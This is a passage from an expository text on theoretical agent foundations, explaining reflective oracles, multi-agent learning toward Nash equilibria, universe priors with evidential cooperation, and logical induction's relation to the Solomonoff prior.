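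An agent can use the oracle to choose the best action. Suppose the left button is worth 0.6 and the right one 0.7. The agent asks the oracle about a machine that simulates both choices and outputs 1 with probability 1/2 plus half the difference (right minus left), which is 0.55. The oracle answers that this is above 1/2, so the agent presses right. If the buttons are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer either way, but either button is then optimal, so the agent never has to confirm that the two values are equal.

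Since the agent is now a machine with access to the oracle, other machines of the same kind can simulate it. Leike and colleagues construct a class of policies for these machines that contains every computable policy and also policies that are optimal given beliefs about the class.

They also prove that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. A program numbers all possible questions and, for each k, tries sets of rounded answers to the first k. It runs the machines for k steps, discards any set that contradicts the results, and tries to extend the remaining sets. The answers eventually converge, though the program cannot determine when they have. This oracle doesn't solve the halting problem, because its random answers obscure too much information.

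### What the repair costs

The agents remain uncomputable. They also have to share one of the many oracles that satisfy the rules, because the oracle determines how their beliefs about one another fit together. If a machine has some probability of producing no output, the oracle reassigns that probability to output 0 or 1, consistently but arbitrarily.

In an unknown environment, a dogmatic prior can still mislead agents that share an oracle, because the oracle doesn't make them explore. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. If all agents do this, they approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable multi-agent environment, even if they don't know its rules at first.

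In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say that the 2016 paper did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly. They supply one for ordinary Bayesian players in known repeated games, and show that all their results are limit-computable. They find it surprising that equilibria with random choices can arise among players who have no prior requirement to randomise.

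Meulemans and colleagues combine reflective oracles with their prior over whole universes, which lets agents that also predict their own actions form consistent predictions of one another.

A prior over universes changes how an agent reasons about agents similar to itself. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two copies of the agent takes only a few more bits to describe than a universe with one, while a universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 1,000 more. The prior therefore gives the universe with two copies a much higher probability than the one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always produces some correlation between an agent's policy and its environment.

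In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice, and cooperates. It follows evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. Under causal decision theory, it would defect, because its choice does not cause the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibria for agents that reason evidentially and prove that their agents approach one of them, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best according to its own beliefs. Someone who rejects evidential reasoning can accept the proof but will not regard the agents' choices as rational.

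### Logical induction

Reflective oracles let uncomputable agents reason about one another. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) instead presents a computable algorithm that can reason about its own future predictions. The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as a claim about a digit of π that hasn't been calculated.

The algorithm works like a market. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for each of a finite number of statements, and a share in a statement pays 1 if it is true. The traders are all the programs that choose their trades in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if, given the proofs found so far, its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader can exploit them. The algorithm meets this criterion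 by simulating more and more traders and finding prices at which their combined trades gain almost nothing.

A statement can refer to its own price, for example "the price of this statement on day n is below 1/2". If the price is clearly below 1/2, the statement is true and traders should buy. If it is clearly above, the statement is false and they should sell. As n grows, the price on day n approaches 1/2. A reflective oracle answers a similar question at random.

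The prices on any given day are computable, but their limits as the days pass are not. Garrabrant and colleagues relate these limits to M by taking symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … that the axioms say nothing about and treating them as unknown bits. Let P(x) be the limiting price of the statement that these bits begin with the string x. There is a constant c > 0 such that, for every x,

P(x) ≥ c · M(x).

P therefore dominates the Solomonoff prior, but M does not dominate P. P is also a true probability measure with no missing probability.

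A trader can show why this must hold. In outline:

1. Suppose that no such constant exists. For k = 1, 2, 3, …, the trader looks for a string x whose price is below 4⁻ᵏ · m, where m is the lower bound on M(x) found so far. Because no constant works, each search eventually succeeds.
2. The trader buys 1/m shares in x, which cost less than 4⁻ᵏ. All its purchases together cost less than 1/3, so its losses are bounded.
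3. Since M(x) is at least m, the shares from each purchase have an average value of at least 1 if the probabilities of the bits are at least those given by M. After k purchases, the average is at least k, so there is some possible sequence of bits for which the shares are worth that much.
4. The possible profits grow without limit, and the trader exploits the market.

Putnam's argument still applies to the daily prices, although computing the sequence that defeats them may take longer than any trader is allowed. The limiting prices are uncomputable, so the argument does not apply to them.

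Logical induction offers a computable procedure whose limit is at least as broad as the Solomonoff prior. But the logical induction criterion does not guarantee how good the probabilities will be at any particular step, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. Logical induction also assigns probabilities without choosing actions, so it does not define an agent or measure intelligence.
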